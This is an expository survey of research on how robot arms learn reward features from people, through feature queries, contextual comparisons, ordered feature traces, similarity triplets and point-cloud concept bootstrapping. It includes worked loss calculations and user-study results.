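Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use "feature query" for a more technical request. A designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the program holds the others fixed, perhaps by moving sliders and watching how the behaviour changes. This worked well with simulated designers on flight-choice and grid-navigation tasks. But Mindermann and colleagues note that the program cannot work out the weight of a feature that is absent from the environment in which the designer answers.

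When the robot's list lacks a feature, a different problem arises, because a person's truthful answer may strengthen a proxy for that feature. Someone may prefer the slower of two movements because the arm is holding a wine glass. If the list includes "speed" but not "fragility", they will probably pick "speed", which increases the program's confidence that slow movement is good for every object.

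### Comparing two paths with one feature in mind

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying diagnoses which features a person neglected, then asks for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis but ask the person to choose between two paths, so the person doesn't have to produce the movement they struggled to demonstrate.

The program starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights, fitted to the demonstrations, and edits it according to the diagnosis. It keeps what it learned about the features that the person demonstrated well. For the neglected features, it makes all weights equally likely, within a limit on the overall size of the weights. If a language model labels a feature irrelevant, the program centres the distribution for that feature's weight on zero, and makes it narrower the more often the model gave that label in ten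 attempts.

For example, suppose the demonstrations give estimated weights of −0.6 for height above the table, 0 for closeness to the face and 0.2 for distance from an apple, each give or take 0.1. The diagnosis is that the person neglected closeness and that the apple is irrelevant. The estimate for height stays the same, and the estimate for the apple moves to 0. The weight on closeness can now lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8, because the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1. Without this edit, the program would start with fairly strong evidence that closeness to the face did not matter to the person, and would have to use its first questions to correct that.

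Merker and colleagues choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Information gain is highest when the answer is hard to predict but would be easy to predict if the weights were known, so pairs on which the person would only be guessing score low. After the edit, most of the uncertainty is about closeness to the face, so the method selects pairs of paths that differ in closeness without the researchers having to specify this.

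The program can also add an explanation to the question, asking the person to focus on the neglected feature. It then interprets the answer as if the other features did not exist. Each answer then provides more information about closeness but no longer shows how much height the person would give up for it.

In simulation, the arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The researchers tried 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. Editing the belief gave an average advantage of 13.0% over standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that edited only the irrelevant features performed worse, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from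 discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

Explanations helped early in the simulations but could do harm later. When the teacher had neglected one feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The weight on that feature kept growing, and the weights on the others shrank because the total size of the weights was limited. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as uncertainty about the neglected one falls, but they have not tested this.

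Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the edited belief and with and without explanations. Judged against the researchers' goals, the edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and combining them improved it most. Participants found explained questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better, but did not reliably prefer them. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The study did not test whether the program would have asked people about the right feature, because a simulated teacher had supplied the initial demonstrations and the program was given the correct diagnosis.

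A test with a real robot arm shows that such comparisons cannot fix a feature that measures the wrong thing. The arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed closer to the cat after ten questions under the standard method than it did with the edited belief. The faulty feature was the one for the stove, which measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Because the stove is large, the arm could pass close to its edge while the measured distance still looked safe. A person who prefers the wider path can increase the weight on distance to the centre, but no answer will make the program measure from the edge.

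### Asking where a feature is better respected

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use what they call a contextual feature query, a question whose answer can change what a feature measures. Their robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature, given the context. The person can choose either state or say that they are equal.

Suppose the arm holds a knife 50 cm from a person in one state and a spoon at the same distance in the other, and the person says the state with the spoon respects their personal space better. The distance feature has the same value in both states, so no weight on it can reproduce this answer. Adding sharpness to the reward as a separate feature would not help the arm choose between paths of the same length, because it holds the same knife on all of them. Instead, the reward for a given distance has to depend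 on whether the utensil is sharp.

To learn this, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a small neural network for each feature. The network takes the feature's original value and the full state, and outputs a new value, which they call a calibrated feature. It has to learn from the answers alone which parts of the state matter, for example that sharpness should affect the distance and the laptop's position should not. The same approach could handle the earlier case of slow glasses and fast saucepans, which no single weight on speed fits, provided that something in the state distinguishes glasses from saucepans.

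Training uses the Bradley–Terry rule. P is the probability, under the current network, that the person says the first state respects the feature better. The number y records the actual answer: 1 for the first state, 0 for the second and 0.5 for "equal". Each answer has this error:

ℓ = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The network adjusts itself to reduce the total over all n answers:

L = (1/n) (λ Σ ℓ over "equal" answers + Σ ℓ over the other answers)

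After an "equal" answer, the error is smallest when the network gives both states the same value, which makes P 0.5 and ℓ 0.69. If the values differ by 2, P is 0.88 and ℓ rises to 1.13. The researchers set the weight λ to 10, so such a mistake counts ten times as much as it would unweighted. "Equal" answers are important because they show where a feature should stop mattering. If the stove is off, for example, a person may consider every distance from it equally good.

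Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in three tabletop scenes. For comparison, they trained multi-task networks on general preferences ("which state do you prefer?") drawn from up to 50 sets of weights. Such a network has to fit all these sets at once, so it may also learn the effects of context. Both methods received 100 questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. The researchers then used a few ordinary preference questions to teach each system ten new reward functions.

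When sharpness affected only the distance to a person, the calibrated features ranked 82.7% of test pairs correctly after five preference questions, compared with 69.1% for the best multi-task network. The largest gap in any scene was 14.9 percentage points. When context affected all three features in a scene, the gaps shrank to between 3.9 and 9.8 points. The single-feature tests somewhat favored the method, because the researchers specified which feature depended on context, so all 100 questions could be about that feature. A real robot would have the same advantage if a person could name the feature.

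The values of the calibrated features often still changed with distance in contexts where distance was irrelevant, such as when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important parts of the range of situations. This was especially likely here because the simulated person ignored the distance to the stove only when its heat was exactly zero, and the program drew the heat at random from a continuous range between 0 and 1. It would almost never have drawn a zero, so the network had hardly any examples of the exception. The problem did not appear in the researchers' study with real people, where the stove had eight possible settings, including off. More deliberate sampling should therefore help, and the researchers also suggest collecting many examples within one important context, perhaps with feature traces.

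The method also depends on what the state already contains. In these scenes, sharpness was one of the numbers in the state, so the person only had to teach the arm how sharpness should affect distance, not how to recognise a sharp object. A kitchen robot with a camera would first need a way to tell a knife from a butter spreader.

### How people wanted sharpness to affect distance

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had twelve people teach their own preferences by answering 100 questions about the distance between the utensil and a person and 100 about the distance between the robot's hand and a stove. For each feature, the researchers trained networks on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants then looked at coloured maps showing where each network and the original feature gave high and low values. Without knowing which map was which, they rated how well each one matched what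 they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28.

| Answers used | Distance to a person | Distance to the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 25 | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

All the trained versions scored reliably higher than the original feature. Training on 50 answers gave reliably higher scores than training on 25, but adding another 50 made little difference. The ratings were still well below 28. Because the participants judged pictures of the feature, the study does not show whether they would have felt comfortable next to the moving arm.

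Before answering, participants wrote a sentence or two describing what they wanted. For the distance to a person, six of the twelve gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two others added that a spoon and a spatula are about equally sharp. The remaining four each wanted something different. One wanted the knife very far away, the fork at half an arm's length and the spoon no closer than a hand's length. Another wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil should enter, and wanted it to be larger for sharper objects. Another wanted the knife and fork anywhere outside a certain range and did not mind where the spoon and spatula went.

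These differences change what the arm should do. Under "the sharper, the further", moving a knife from 1 m away to 1.5 m away is always an improvement, but for someone who only wants it outside a certain range, the same movement may be a pointless detour. The real variation is probably larger than the count, since the researchers put all the vague descriptions into one group, and six people who write "further away" may have six different distances in mind. The instructions also told participants they would be teaching the effect of sharpness, so the study cannot show how many would have thought of it unprompted.

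Opinions on the stove varied similarly. Seven people wanted the robot's hand to stay further away as the heat increased. One of the others wanted it outside a fixed circle, and another made an exception for when it held a spatula. One participant didn't want the hand directly above the stove even when it was cold.

### What a question costs and what it yields

Cakmak and Thomaz timed the questions that Simon asked:

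| Question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was this movement right? | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Can you show me from here? | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Does this feature matter, or can it vary? | 9.6 | 7.2 |

A feature question took about half as long in total as a request for a demonstration. People took 4.1 seconds on average to answer, excluding the few who did not understand the question and needed the experimenter to repeat it. Tests with simulated teachers never show this delay. A feature question only works if the person understands which feature the robot means.

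Answering comparisons is also physically easier than guiding an arm. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with those of the twelve people who gave extra demonstrations in their earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons (17.4 versus 24.2), but with twelve people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Within the newer study, explanations reduced the workload from about 25 to about 17, so naming the feature seems to save effort even though it gives people more to read.

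In the mushroom study, people who had to say which mushroom was better on every feature, such as colour and smell, took longer and were more frustrated than people who only chose between mushrooms. A third group answered all the same questions and also described which features mattered, yet did not report significantly more frustration than the people who only chose. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing important features feels more natural than commenting on all of them. But it would be odd for extra work to reduce frustration, and each group had only twelve people, so the difference may come from who happened to be in each group.

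A choice between two paths conveys at most one bit of information. If the person also names one of seven features as the reason, which takes a few more seconds, the answer can convey up to 3.8 bits. All of that information is about the weights, which describe the trade-offs in one task. If the person balances speed and safety differently in another task, the arm has to ask again.

A contextual feature query has three possible answers, so it conveys at most 1.6 bits, but the arm can reuse what it learns. A person who has taught it how sharpness affects personal space does not have to repeat the lesson when the arm switches from setting the table to emptying the dishwasher. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues expected 100 such questions to take eight to ten minutes. The ratings levelled off after 50, which would take four or five minutes. Teaching three features would therefore take about a quarter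 of an hour, plus the time for five or ten ordinary comparisons for each new task.

Asking people about features is manageable for three features but too much for thirty. Half of the participants shared a general rule about sharp utensils, so a robot could start from that rule and ask questions to find out where a particular person departs from it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues think this starting point is useful but not enough without personal teaching, and they did not measure how many questions it would save.

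## Teaching a feature with ordered examples

A contextual feature query can change what an existing feature measures, but a robot arm that has no feature for distance to a person needs a new one. An engineer could write it, but the person who notices the arm carrying a mug too close to their face is rarely an engineer. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes that this person teach the feature by moving the arm by hand about ten times. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features.

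To teach the feature, people only have to put positions in order. Giving each position a number, such as 0.7 for closeness, would be the most direct lesson, but a network would need a very large number of these labels to learn the feature everywhere the arm can reach. People are also better at comparing positions than at giving exact numbers.

The personal-space feature in these experiments has an exact formula, which the researchers used to check what the arm had learned:

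φ(s) = max(0.3 − √((f/3)² + g²), 0)

f is how far the gripper is in front of the person and g is how far it is to their side, both in metres. The feature is 0 at 30 cm to the side, but it is 0.2 at 30 cm in front and only reaches 0 at 90 cm. Seen from above, the zone is an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The formula leaves out height, so a gripper at knee level counts the same as one at face level. It also measures f and g along fixed directions in the room, because the state contains the person's position but not which way they are facing. If the person turned their chair, the feature would be wrong, and the state would contain no sign of the error.

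### From a movement to comparisons

To give a feature trace, the teacher places the gripper right in front of the person, where the feature is strongest, and leads it away until the feature is absent. The program records the states along the way. The teacher then repeats this in other directions, moving the gripper further straight ahead than to the side. The traces need to vary because repeating the same one adds no information.

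In every pair of states from the same trace, the feature should be stronger in the earlier state than in the later one. The traces in the 2022 experiments had 31 states on average, and 31 states form 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs. Ten such traces therefore give 4,650 ordered pairs. The program trains a network to reproduce these orderings by reducing this error:

L_order = −Σ ln P(s over s′)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the earlier state s ranks above the later state s′. Suppose a trace has three states, and the network gives them the values 2, 1 and 0.5, in that order. The probabilities for the three pairs are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.62, and the error is 0.99. If the network gave the values in the opposite order, the error would be 3.99.

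Because the rule works with probabilities, it can tolerate small mistakes by the teacher. If the teacher's hand slips and two neighbouring states end up in the wrong order, only one of that movement's 465 comparisons is wrong. But the 4,650 comparisons are far from independent, because they all come from ten movements. If the teacher never lowers the gripper below chest height, the comparisons give the network no information about what happens at knee height.

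### Tying the traces together

Ordered pairs only connect states within the same trace. The network could give one trace values that fall from 3 to 1 and another values that fall from 9 to 7, and both would be in perfect order. To prevent this, the method assumes that the feature is equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end of every trace. Ten starts form 45 pairs and ten ends form another 45, which makes 90 equivalence pairs. They have their own error:

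L_equal = −Σ (ln P(s over s′) + ln P(s′ over s))

A pair contributes least, 1.39, when its two values are equal and both probabilities are 0.5. Two ends with values of 1 and 7 would contribute 6.0.

The equivalence pairs teach the arm that distance in front counts differently from distance at the side. The network learns from a forward trace that 40 cm is closer than 80 cm, and from a sideways trace that 10 cm is closer than 30 cm, but neither ordering relates the two directions. Only the equivalence pairs, which tie the ends of the traces together, teach it that 90 cm in front is as acceptable as 30 cm to the side, so the shape of the zone depends heavily on where the teacher stops each trace.

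The total error is L_order + λL_equal. With so few equivalence pairs, training can produce a feature whose start and end values differ from trace to trace. The researchers therefore included each of these pairs five times and set λ to 10, which makes the 90 pairs count as much as 4,500, almost as many as the ordered pairs. The network is small, with two layers of 64 units. Its input is 27 numbers that give the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects. The program rescales the network's output so that the weights on different features are comparable.

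When a trace can't start where the feature is strongest, the teacher can give a percentage, such as 50% for a start at half strength. Before comparing this start with the others, the program adds half of the feature's range to the start's value, so training pushes that value towards the middle of the range. The teacher then has to give numbers, which the method was meant to avoid, but only one or two per trace.

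### Going back to the push

The new feature's weight starts at zero, and the program sets it using the push that prompted the lesson. The program returns the arm to where it was before the lesson, works out how the push would have changed the rest of the path, and shifts the weight by a fraction, called the step size, of the change in the feature's total. If closeness adds up to 6 along the original path and 2 along the corrected one, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to −0.4, and the arm plans a new path that stays further away.

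The program changes only one weight per push, the one for the feature that changed most, on the assumption that people usually try to correct one thing at a time. After a lesson, it treats the new feature as the one that changed most. Otherwise, a push that moved the mug away from the face and lowered it slightly would still make the arm skim the table.

A robot that starts with no features needs more teaching. The teacher gives traces for each feature in turn, then a few demonstrations of the whole task to set the weights.

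### Lessons from an expert and from novices

Someone familiar with the algorithm gave the first lessons, on a real arm with seven joints. They covered six features:

| Feature | Where a trace starts | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the table | high above the table | down to the surface |
| tilt of the cup | cup upside down | cup upright |
| closeness to a laptop | above the laptop | 30 cm away horizontally |
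| the same, tested with the laptop in a new place | above the laptop, which moves between traces | 30 cm away horizontally |
| personal space | right in front of the person | further in front than to the side |
| being above or between two objects | above an object, or between the two | away from both |

The researchers compared each learned feature with its formula at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Distance to the table and closeness to the laptop needed only four traces. More complicated features needed more, and after ten traces the feature for two objects had the right general shape but lacked fine detail. With more traces, errors generally fell and the choice of traces mattered less.

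The test with the moved laptop checks whether the system learned a proxy for distance from the laptop. If the laptop never moves during the lesson, "distance from this spot on the table" orders the states just as well, so the teacher has to move the laptop between traces to separate the two. The researchers did not include a version of the personal-space feature with the person in a new place, even though a person in a kitchen is more likely to move than a laptop.

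Another proxy was the orientation of the arm's joints. If the wrist turns steadily as a teacher leads the gripper away from a face, the wrist's angle fits the trace as well as the distance does. With so few traces, the network often learned such accidental patterns when its input was the full 97 numbers, which included the orientation of every joint. Bobu and colleagues cut the input to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the gripper's orientation. The errors for personal space and the moved laptop were still much higher than with positions alone.

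In the main experiments, the researchers therefore gave the network either positions or orientations, whichever the feature depended on. A robot in a kitchen would not get this substantial hint. The researchers also tried having the program choose the input automatically. It briefly trains one network on each kind of input with half of the traces, then keeps the kind that does better on the other half. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. The robot could also ask the person whether position or orientation matters, which is an ordinary feature query.

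Twelve people who did not know the method then taught three of the features: distance to the table, closeness to the laptop and personal space. All had a technical background, and most were young men. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. After about ten minutes of practice on a simpler feature, they gave ten traces for each of the three. The features they taught were much closer to the formulas than untrained networks were (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but twelve people are too few to conclude that novices teach as well as experts.

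Participants said they knew which traces to give but had trouble producing them with a mouse. Those who did better than average on all three features had also been more confident of success before they saw any results. A robot might therefore learn something about a feature's quality by asking people how well they think they taught it.

### Building a reward on taught features

To test whether an accurate feature leads to better behaviour, the researchers compared their method with a standard alternative, in which a larger network learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In the first comparison, the robot had all but one of the features it needed. The missing feature was distance to the table, closeness to the laptop or personal space. The alternative also received the known features, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces (61 states against 31).

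The taught features led to a more accurate reward than the alternative method at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001). They also led to paths that scored better under the true reward when the robot planned between 100 random pairs of positions. When personal space was the missing feature, the alternative method learned roughly where the person was, but not how to balance staying away from them against staying near the table. Features taught by novices also led to a more accurate reward, even though the alternative method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert, not the novices, gave the corrections that set the weights.

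Bobu and colleagues give several reasons for this result. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters, whereas a trace conveys only the first. A good demonstration also avoids the states that the person dislikes. When a robot is learning to carry coffee, a trace for personal space starts with the mug close to someone's face, so the network gets examples from the region the arm should avoid. Finally, a trace shows how each of its states compares with the others, while a demonstration gives only one judgement on the whole path.

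When the robot had to build the entire reward from taught features, the results were less clear. The researchers tested rewards with one, two and three features, giving their own method ten traces per feature plus one, two or three demonstrations, and the alternative method 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With an expert teacher, the taught features were more accurate overall, but when only distance to the table mattered, both methods led to equally good paths. The novices' features gave no reliable advantage. All of them were somewhat wrong, so the robot had no accurate feature to weight, whereas one slightly wrong feature beside two correct ones does limited damage. The researchers expect lessons on a real arm to go better than lessons with a mouse, but they could not test this at the time.

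They also suggest checking a new feature before the robot uses it. The program could measure its confidence again with the feature added, or show the person pictures of where the feature is high and low and let them reject it. Seeing such pictures made the participants more confident that they had taught well, but that confidence is only useful if people can also recognise a bad feature from the pictures.

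### Concepts that are hard to trace

The experimenters told the novices which features to teach, so the study tested whether people can convey a definition they have just heard. The person in the kitchen has only the feeling that the arm came too close, and has to work out what about the movement bothered them. The study did not test whether someone in that position can come up with useful traces.

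Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a concept too abstract for anyone to know how to trace. A teacher who tries to show it by guiding the gripper away from their face teaches the program about distance, which is only one part of comfort. The orderings will fit well, and the program cannot detect that the teacher meant more.

Sharp boundaries are hard to teach for another reason. If the person wants the arm outside a fixed zone and doesn't care where it goes beyond that, the feature should be constant inside the zone and drop to zero at the edge. Minimising the ordering error pushes each state's value below the one before, so the learned feature tends to slope gradually instead. Slowing down near objects is also hard to demonstrate, because the teacher would have to cover many combinations of speed and distance.

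Fragility raises a more basic problem. Leading the arm through the kitchen doesn't change how fragile an object is, so no single movement goes from fragile to sturdy. But neither of the two errors requires a trace to be a continuous movement. The teacher could put a wine glass, a mug and a saucepan in front of the arm, one after another, and the program could use their order in the same way. The state would then have to contain something that distinguishes the objects. In these experiments it contained only positions, so the network would have received the same input for a wine glass and a saucepan in the same place.

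### Tracing with a headset, and by moving objects

Recording a trace on a real arm can be dangerous, because a trace for personal space starts with the machine in front of someone's face, and one about sharp utensils might start with a knife there. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) avoids this risk by having the teacher wear a headset and move a virtual arm. The teacher can grab any section of the arm and turn its joint, or drag the gripper and let the software work out the joint angles. Many real arms sense a push only at the gripper, so the headset can also allow more kinds of traces.

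The researchers collected 20 traces each for distance to the table, closeness to a laptop and personal space, both with the headset and on a real arm of a different make from the original. They then trained features on random sets of ten traces. The errors were similar for headset and real-arm traces. For the laptop feature, the headset traces did better on average, because the researchers could display a translucent column above the laptop to show the teacher where to start. On a real table, it is hard to judge whether a gripper high in the air is directly over the laptop.

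With both kinds of lesson, the arm learned a larger personal-space zone than the formula prescribes. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the teacher wanted the robot to stay further away than the formula requires. If so, the arm learned the teacher's own version of personal space, and the formula was the wrong standard. But careless stopping would produce the same result. Because the researchers gave all the traces themselves, the study can't show which explanation is right or how comfortable other people would be with the headset.

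In October 2026, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* extended feature traces to moved objects, so that a teacher can give a trace by sliding a laptop away from the arm's path. The network receives the gripper's position relative to each object, so sliding the laptop 20 cm to the left changes the input in the same way as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right. Both kinds of trace can therefore train the same feature.

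The difference between them appears when two objects stand side by side. The researchers placed a cup next to the laptop, and the arm was supposed to avoid only the laptop. When the arm moved away in the traces, none of the networks learned which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both had stood. When the teacher moved the laptop and left the cup, the network with relative positions learned something close to the intended feature. Two other networks, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too large an area. The original 2021 network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

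The researchers also taught a feature that applies only when the arm is carrying an open cup. They gave ordinary traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces with a closed one. Training pushes all the states in the "no preference" traces towards the same value, so these traces serve much the same purpose as the "equal" answers to contextual feature queries. The two networks that had done worse before had almost no error with the closed cup, so no design was best at everything. The researchers made all these traces themselves and have yet to run a user study.

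The networks could distinguish open from closed cups because someone had entered a list of attributes for each object by hand. One possible attribute is "fragile". A robot arm with this system could learn to keep its distance from fragile things, but a person would have to label every new glass.

### Learning a feature nobody has named

In all of these lessons, the teacher chooses the feature. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had a program find one instead. They started with four hand-written driving features (staying in lane, speed, heading and distance to another car) and added a small network as a fifth. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two ways of driving they preferred, and the program adjusted the network and the feature weights together until the reward fitted their answers.

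On 75 further questions, adding the fifth feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for every driver but one. The four hand-written features already fit that driver better than any other. With those four alone, the best path was almost identical for nearly every driver, and adding the fifth made the paths differ more between drivers.

However, the program learned a mix of concepts rather than a single one. One driver's feature combined heading, staying on the road and avoiding the other car, all of which the hand-written features already covered in some form. It also had the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the gap was growing, this driver's feature began to favour being in front, but the input did not help in the same way for every driver. A method like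 this can improve a robot's predictions, but someone then has to work out what the new feature means.

### Asking which movements are alike

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also doesn't require the teacher to name features, but it separates learning what matters from learning what the person wants. The robot shows three paths and asks which two are most similar. Suppose the first path carries the mug behind a seated person's chair, the second goes around the far side of the table, and the third is nearly the same as the first but passes the person's face. Someone thinking about personal space will pair the first two, although they look very different on the screen. Two people who want opposite things, such as a mug close to the laptop and a mug far from it, can give the same answers.

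The program trains a network that turns each path into a short list of numbers, six in these experiments, so that similar paths get similar lists. For each answer it uses this error:

ℓ(A, B, C) = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

A and B are the two paths that the person paired, C is the third, and d is the squared distance between two paths' lists. The error is zero when A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin α. Because A and B are interchangeable, the program also calculates the error with the two swapped and adds it to the first.

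In a simple case, each list has one number and α is 1. If the network gives A, B and C the values 1, 3 and 2, then d(A, B) is 4 and d(A, C) is 1, so the error is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The swapped version also gives an error of 4, for a total of 8. If training changes the values to 1, 1.5 and 3, both errors are zero.

None of the six numbers is tied to a particular concept, so the robot still has to learn what each person wants. It keeps the network fixed and learns a reward from the person's choices between two paths. In the main simulation, a path consisted of 21 states with 97 numbers each, and the simulated person judged similarity by distance to the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop and personal space. The researchers measured how well a weighted sum of the six numbers could recover each of these features. With 1,000 similarity questions, their method did better than all the alternatives,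 including networks trained on the same number of preference questions. It also made new preferences easier to learn.

With only 100 questions, the arm's representation barely helped with learning preferences. The networks trained on preferences also did poorly, often worse than a network with random values. The researchers think this happened because preferences can teach a network features that merely accompany what people like, and starting from the wrong features is worse than starting from none.

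Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each in a version with only two features, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues trained one network on all 1,000 answers. It was about twice as good as a random network at recovering the two features. It also predicted participants' choices better (p = 0.025), but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. The network did almost as well at predicting a person's choices when it was trained without that person's similarity answers. Many people can therefore share the work of answering, and someone with a new robot might not have to answer any similarity questions.

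Participants sometimes found the paths hard to compare. Two paths could look alike from one angle and different from another, and some people did not know how to weigh the features when two paths matched on one and differed on the other. Their answer then depends on which feature they consider more important, and the question is no longer neutral about what they want. The experimenters had also explained both features beforehand, so this study, like the one on feature traces, did not test whether a robot can learn a concern that only the person knows about.

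If a person knows that the arm needs a feature for personal space, giving ten traces takes far less effort than answering a thousand comparisons, and it produces a single function that they can inspect. Similarity questions make more sense for a manufacturer who wants to give every robot a reasonable starting representation and can spread the questions over many people. What the answers can reveal still depends on what the paths show. If the arm holds the same mug in every path, nobody's answers can reveal that they care about fragility.

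Several later projects use sets of three examples for robots that see through a camera. *What Matters to You?* (2023) asks people to rank the three by preference and treats examples ranked close together as similar. The question is therefore no longer neutral, as the original was, and the resulting representation may suit one person's tastes better than another's. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines agreement between a robot and a person directly in terms of these sets. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses them to learn one representation for robots with different bodies, so that what one arm is taught might carry over to another.

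Researchers have also used the question outside robotics. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), participants watched three short clips at a time and picked the odd one out based on what the people in them were doing. The researchers used the answers for 24,096 sets of three, drawn from 200 clips, to make a video model's distances between clips match human judgements. They tested the model on 50 clips that weren't in the training questions.

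## Teaching a concept from camera images and 3D scans

In the lessons with feature traces, the network received the positions of the arm, the laptop and the person as a short list of exact numbers. In a real kitchen, the robot has to use a point cloud from a depth camera instead, which is a set of thousands of points on the surfaces facing the camera. It has to determine from these points whether the mug is too close to someone's face.

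### Why raw data needs more labels

Labels rule out the functions that disagree with them, and the more inputs a network has, the more functions remain. For a rough count, suppose the input is a list of yes-or-no facts that vary independently, and the concept is one of them. After ten labelled scenes, the chance that any other given fact has matched every label is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With 27 facts, the expected number of matches is 26 / 1,024, or 0.03. With 10,000 facts, it is about ten, so about ten proxies fit the labels as well as the concept does. If the network can also use rules of the form "these two facts agree", those 10,000 facts give 50 million such rules, of which about 49,000 fit.

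The points in a real scan are not independent, so the count is only an illustration. A second problem with raw data is that no single point determines whether the concept applies. A network given the positions of a mug and a can needs little more than a subtraction to judge whether they are "near" each other. If it gets a point cloud instead, it has to estimate where the centre of a half-hidden mug is, and its answer has to stay the same when the camera moves and every number in the input changes. A few hundred labels are too few to teach all of this along with the concept.

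### Letting a simple version do the labelling

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, get most of the labels from a program instead of the person. Their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, relies on a simulator, where every scene exists in two forms. One is a short list with the position, orientation and bounding box of each object. The other is the point cloud that a camera in the scene would record. When a person looks at the scene and says that the mug is near the can, the answer is correct for both forms:

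φ*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h)

Here φ* is the person's concept, s is the scene, o_l is the short list and o_h is the point cloud. The method learns two features, φ_l from the lists and φ_h from the point clouds.

The program shows the person simulated scenes and collects a yes or no for each. It trains a small network, φ_l, on these answers. It then generates 80,000 random scenes with different household objects and camera positions, and φ_l labels each one. A larger network, φ_h, is trained to predict those labels from the point clouds. The real arm can't use φ_l because the exact list it needs isn't available in a kitchen, but it can use φ_h, which needs only the camera.

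Bobu and colleagues tested nine spatial concepts. Three, "near" and two versions of "above", depend mainly on where the objects are. The other six also depend on an object's shape and orientation. For example, a bowl is upright if its opening points up, and a hammer has a front but a box does not.

For comparison, the researchers trained the larger network directly on the answers, without φ_l. With up to 1,000 answers, it reached about 70% accuracy on the three simpler concepts, but it did no better than guessing on the other six. With Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, 500 answers were enough for at least 80% accuracy on most of the concepts. Each of those answers led to 160 machine-made labels.

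In these experiments, a set of formulas acted as the teacher instead of a person. To simulate careless answers, the researchers flipped some at random. The method still worked with error rates of 1% to 10%, but performed much worse at 25%. The researchers caution that people's mistakes may not be random.

### Fewer answers or less time

Most of these concepts are slow to learn from random scenes, because two objects placed at random are rarely one above the other. For concepts other than "near" and "forward", the random scenes contained on average only eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones, so 500 questions would yield about 37 positive examples. A person who arranges the objects can make half of the scenes positive, but an expert user needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and only two minutes to label 100 ready-made ones.

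The program can also look for useful scenes itself. It mixes random scenes with ones for which φ_l currently gives a value near 0.5, and adds slightly altered copies of scenes that received the rarer answer. This works because φ_l is small enough to retrain after every 100 answers. At the expert's speed, the 500 yes-or-no answers take ten minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, Bobu and colleagues reached the same 80% with 200 arranged scenes, which would take twenty minutes.

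Three feature queries also sped up the learning of all nine concepts. The program asked whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. Each answer let it delete inputs from the short list. Such questions would be useless for a point cloud, because nobody can say whether an individual point matters.

### Moving a mug with the learned feature

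The researchers then used φ_h on a real Franka arm with a colour-and-depth camera. A user chose a concept, an object to move and a reference object. The program separated the two objects' points from the rest of the scene and tried new positions for the first object by shifting its points. It scored each position with φ_h and repeated the search around the best ones. The arm then grasped the object and put it in the best position found.

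This produced good positions even for objects not in the training data, though the researchers give no success rate. The program had trouble when one object hid much of another, and the moved object sometimes hit the reference object because φ_h does not account for collisions.

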